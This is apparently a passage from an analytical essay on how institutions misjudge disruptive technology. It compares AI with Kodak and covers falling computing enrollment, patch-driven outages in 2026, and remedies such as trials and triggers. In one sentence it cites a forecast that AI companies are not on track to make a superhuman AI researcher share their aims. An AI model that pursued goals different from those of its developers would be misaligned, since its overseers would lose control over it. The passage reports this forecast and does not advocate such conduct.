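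AI also affects more kinds of work than digital photography did. Kodak faced the loss of one product, and Fujifilm could take its chemistry into drugs and cosmetics. If AI can do most skilled work, an institution has fewer safe fields to move into. AI may also affect it in more ways, because its customers, rivals and suppliers are all changing at once. Breadth helps in that AI does not reach every field at the same speed. Kodak and Polaroid faced digital photography at the same time, but a hospital can first watch what AI does to software companies.

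Institutions can now also ask AI systems for advice, which Kodak could not. These systems forecast public events about as well as professional human forecasters, so an institution can get hundreds of cheap forecasts that are not influenced by its managers' career worries. This could reduce errors caused by mistaken beliefs. But a question such as who will win an election has a public answer and plenty of public evidence, while a college's enrollment in five years depends on private facts and on decisions the college has not made yet. If managers supply the assumptions, the AI may also repeat them with more confidence. Kodak's head of market intelligence had warned the company in 1981, so a shortage of advice was not its problem.

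AI resembles the earlier technologies in the ways that made organizations misjudge themselves, but organizations may have much less time to notice their mistakes. Kodak bought a drug company, found that it was a mistake, and sold it seven years before film sales began to fall. An institution that makes a similar mistake about AI in 2027 may not have that much time to spare. If AI is unlike every earlier technology, the old cases are not evidence about it, but that would not make any institution's plan more likely to be right.

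### Computing departments

The three-part test requires a dated trend forecast, a dated local forecast and a known outcome that contradicts it. University computing departments have the clearest outcome so far. Undergraduate enrollment in the United States rose 0.6 percent in fall 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), but enrollment in computing programs fell more than 12 percent, as Business Standard reported from the same data.

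MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes the boom that came before. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computing undergraduates grew every year for nine years, from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024. Then it fell by 17 percent, to 555. Average growth had been almost 10 percent a year, so a planner who extended the trend would have expected about 740 students in 2025, a third more than the university got. At Carleton College in Minnesota, MarketWatch counted 73 computing majors among the seniors and 34 among the juniors. Stanford awarded 70 fewer computing bachelor's degrees in 2026, a fall of almost 14 percent, according to Bensen (2026), in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*

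AI may not be the only cause. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions affordability, new limits on federal loans for graduate students, and uncertainty about AI. The loan limits can hardly explain a fall among undergraduates, though. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that hiring of entry-level software developers has slowed. Its headline also points to a possible channel error, since a department may lose majors while more students from other subjects want to take one or two of its courses.

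Tennessee and Carleton still don't pass the test, because neither seems to have published a dated forecast of its own enrollment or of AI's progress. Universities normally forecast enrollment to set their budgets, so both probably have unpublished enrollment forecasts. A department that wrote in 2023 that AI would transform programming, and planned for more majors, made a direction error, while one that expected a boom in programming jobs to continue was wrong about the trend.

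### Agencies that rushed to patch

Government cyber agencies come closer, because they published dated trend forecasts. In May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that AI would uncover many hidden flaws in quick succession, forcing companies and governments to update their systems fast (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). On June 22 the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, published the Five Eyes statement, which one of its directors had signed. The statement urged leaders to speed up the installation of security updates.

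The trend forecast was right. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A series of outages hit large organizations the same month. AP's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) lists Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA. The government found no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

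Officials tied the NSA's outage to patching more clearly than they did any other. Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026) reports that the agency's internal classified network failed intermittently on November 17, and that by the evening the agency had closed its campus to most employees. The director of national intelligence blamed the patching of flaws in the programming language PHP, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. A source told Matishak that classified work continued. Nobody has said whether AI found the flaws.

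The NSA case doesn't pass the test either, although it looks like a channel error because the signatories told leaders to prepare for breaches and one of their own networks then failed during maintenance. The Five Eyes statement doesn't include a forecast of what faster patching would do to the agencies' own computers. Advice to patch quickly doesn't imply that patches never fail, and an agency may accept some outages to keep attackers out.

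However, the agencies could have made a rough forecast knowing nothing about AI beyond the published trend. If each patch has one chance in 1,000 of causing a serious outage, an organization that installs 60 patches a month has a 6 percent chance of an outage that month. If it installs 1,200, the chance is 70 percent, and if hurried testing also doubles the risk of each patch, the chance is 91 percent. Patches usually arrive in bundles, so the real numbers would differ.

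The agencies were not alone. Yuval Itzchakov, who works for a security company, told The Straits Times that emergency patches now reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. However, the banks in the same article were still working through their patches.

### School systems and AI companies

A school system might ban students from using AI because officials expect it to ruin homework, or because they want another year to think. The ban alone doesn't reveal what they expect. Nobody could later show that they had misjudged AI's effect on their schools unless they had said beforehand what they expected, such as how many students would go on using AI at home or how reading scores would change.

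AI companies have made the boldest trend forecasts. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many of their chief executives predict a century of progress in a few years. The most specific forecasts of what AI will do to these companies come from outsiders. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by how a company would treat its own staff, for example whether it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland and colleagues also forecast that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share the companies' aims, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one.

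Anthropic has published a graph of how much of its research work AI has automated, which measures the recent past. Neither the graph nor METR's report is a dated local forecast, which would state what share of its research staff the company expects to need at the end of 2027, or how much of its advantage it expects to keep once AI does the research for every rival too. If AI companies have such forecasts and publish them, they would be the first incumbents to have their forecasts tested on a technology they are building themselves.

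### Outsiders, if mistaken beliefs are the problem

An institution whose managers share a mistaken belief needs forecasts from people who don't share it. The evidence for using outside forecasts comes mainly from bridge and railway projects, and the evidence for bringing in outsiders comes from the drug companies that took up gene therapy through alliances and acquisitions.

Outsiders fail when everyone holds the same belief, as they did about printing electronic mail. With AI, the difficulty is choosing between outsiders who disagree. It would be better for an institution to write one plan for each predicted date and see which steps appear in both than to average the dates. If one group expects a large effect in 2 years and another in 15, the average is 8.5 years, which neither group expects. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI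 2027*.

Acting on a wrong forecast harms an institution whether the forecast predicts too little change or too much. An institution that plans for AI by comparing it with cash machines and electricity will act far too late if the AI Futures Project is right. One that trusts the AI Futures Project may repeat General Motors' mistake. Tennessee took nine years to build its computing program up from 291 students, so a university that closed such a department in 2027 could not quickly reopen it if demand came back.

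### Money and separate units, if profits and routines are the problem

Better forecasts do little for an institution whose budget rewards the old work. It has to change how it allocates money. Suppose a computing department has 600 majors, who each take four of its courses a year, and the university funds it by the number of majors. If the majors fall to 500 and 400 students from other subjects each take one course, the department still fills 2,400 course places, but its budget falls by 17 percent. Its managers then have a strong reason to defend the old degree and little reason to teach students from other subjects. Funding the department by course places would remove the reason to defend the old degree, and it would not require a forecast about AI.

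The banks in November's outages faced a similar problem. John Cosgrove, a security adviser, told The Straits Times that they had used AI for short-term efficiency and cost-cutting, and had built up a "technical deficit" as a result. Whitehouse made a similar complaint about the whole industry, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. A bank with this problem may know exactly what AI is doing to its software and still not pay for the people to test it.

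Setting up a separate unit, as Clark Gilbert advised newspapers to do, is a stronger remedy, and the later study of booksellers and phone companies gives it some support. But Kodak also ran digital photography as a separate business, and changing the organization could not create profits that the market did not offer.

A separate unit costs money every year until the change arrives, and if the change is slow, the parent may lose patience, as Blockbuster did. The unit may also draw the best people away from the work that still earns money. Patching is poorly suited to a separate unit because the people who test an update have to know the systems it will change.

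### Trials and triggers, if nobody could have known

Where the effect is unpredictable, an institution can run small trials and decide in advance what result would make it change course. Such trials can expose wrong forecasts about AI, as METR's first trial with developers did. That trial's result was out of date within a year, so an institution would have to repeat its trials about as often as it replaces its AI tools.

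An agency can test every patch on a few machines first. Suppose it receives 1,000 patches, 10 of them faulty, and a faulty patch does 10 units of damage if it reaches every machine. Installing every patch on all machines at once would do 100 units of damage. Installing each patch on 5 percent of machines for a week first would reduce that to 5, but would meanwhile leave the other machines open to attack. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 and 1,363 that attackers had used, or about 1.4 percent (The Straits Times). If that rate applied here, attackers would use 14 of the 1,000 flaws the patches fix. If a tenth of those attacks hit the agency during its week of waiting, it would suffer 1.4 breaches.

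Waiting would then be cheaper as long as a breach costs less than about 68, or seven times the cost of an outage. An ordinary office might accept that, but an intelligence agency probably would not. Bressers suggests working out which flaws need attention first, so that an organization can fix those few quickly and test the rest properly. This works only if the organization can guess reasonably well which flaws attackers will use.

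Triggers have less evidence behind them, and Kodak's history shows how hard they are to design. If Kodak had agreed in 1980 to transform itself once film sales fell, the trigger would have gone off in 2001, which was too late. If it had chosen the first million-pixel sensor as the trigger, it would have acted in 1986, about 15 years too early. It needed a sign that came after the technology was ready but before its income fell, such as the price of a complete digital camera falling to what ordinary families would pay.

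For computing departments, the number of new majors is a sign of this kind. Carleton's students must choose a major by the end of their second year, so the college can see a fall in new majors about two years before the number of degrees falls. Stanford's degree count, by contrast, mostly reflects choices that students made around 2024. A department could agree to stop replacing staff who retire if the number of new majors falls by a quarter in a year.

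Chance causes larger percentage swings in enrollment in small departments. If 50 students choose a major in a typical year, chance alone will produce a count at least a quarter lower in about 3 percent of years. With 15 students, it will do so in about 18 percent. A small department that cut staff after every such drop would often do so unnecessarily, so it should wait for a second bad year or pool its data with similar colleges. Waiting a year would do little harm unless AI spreads quickly, in which case it would do a lot.

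### Plans that already use these remedies

The Five Eyes statement partly covers two remedies. It calls on leaders to give their cyber security chiefs authority and resources, which changes who controls the money, and to test their incident response plans, which is a kind of trial. It recommends regular attention as threats change but sets no trigger, such as a monthly number of flaws above which an organization would hire more testers or slow its less urgent updates. Whitehouse's warning about a patch wave gave organizations several months to prepare. It is probably the year's best local forecast by a public body, since he described the extra work that would fall on governments as well as companies.

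The American Planning Association's advice to use outside forecasts offers little help with a computing degree, because the only comparable collapse is still under way.

Kapoor and colleagues have founded a research organization that aims to give early warning of automated AI research by repeatedly testing AI agents. A university or a ministry could use those tests to decide when to act, at almost no cost. It would have to write down now what it would do if expert reviewers began accepting papers AI had written on its own, and who in the institution would have the power to do it.
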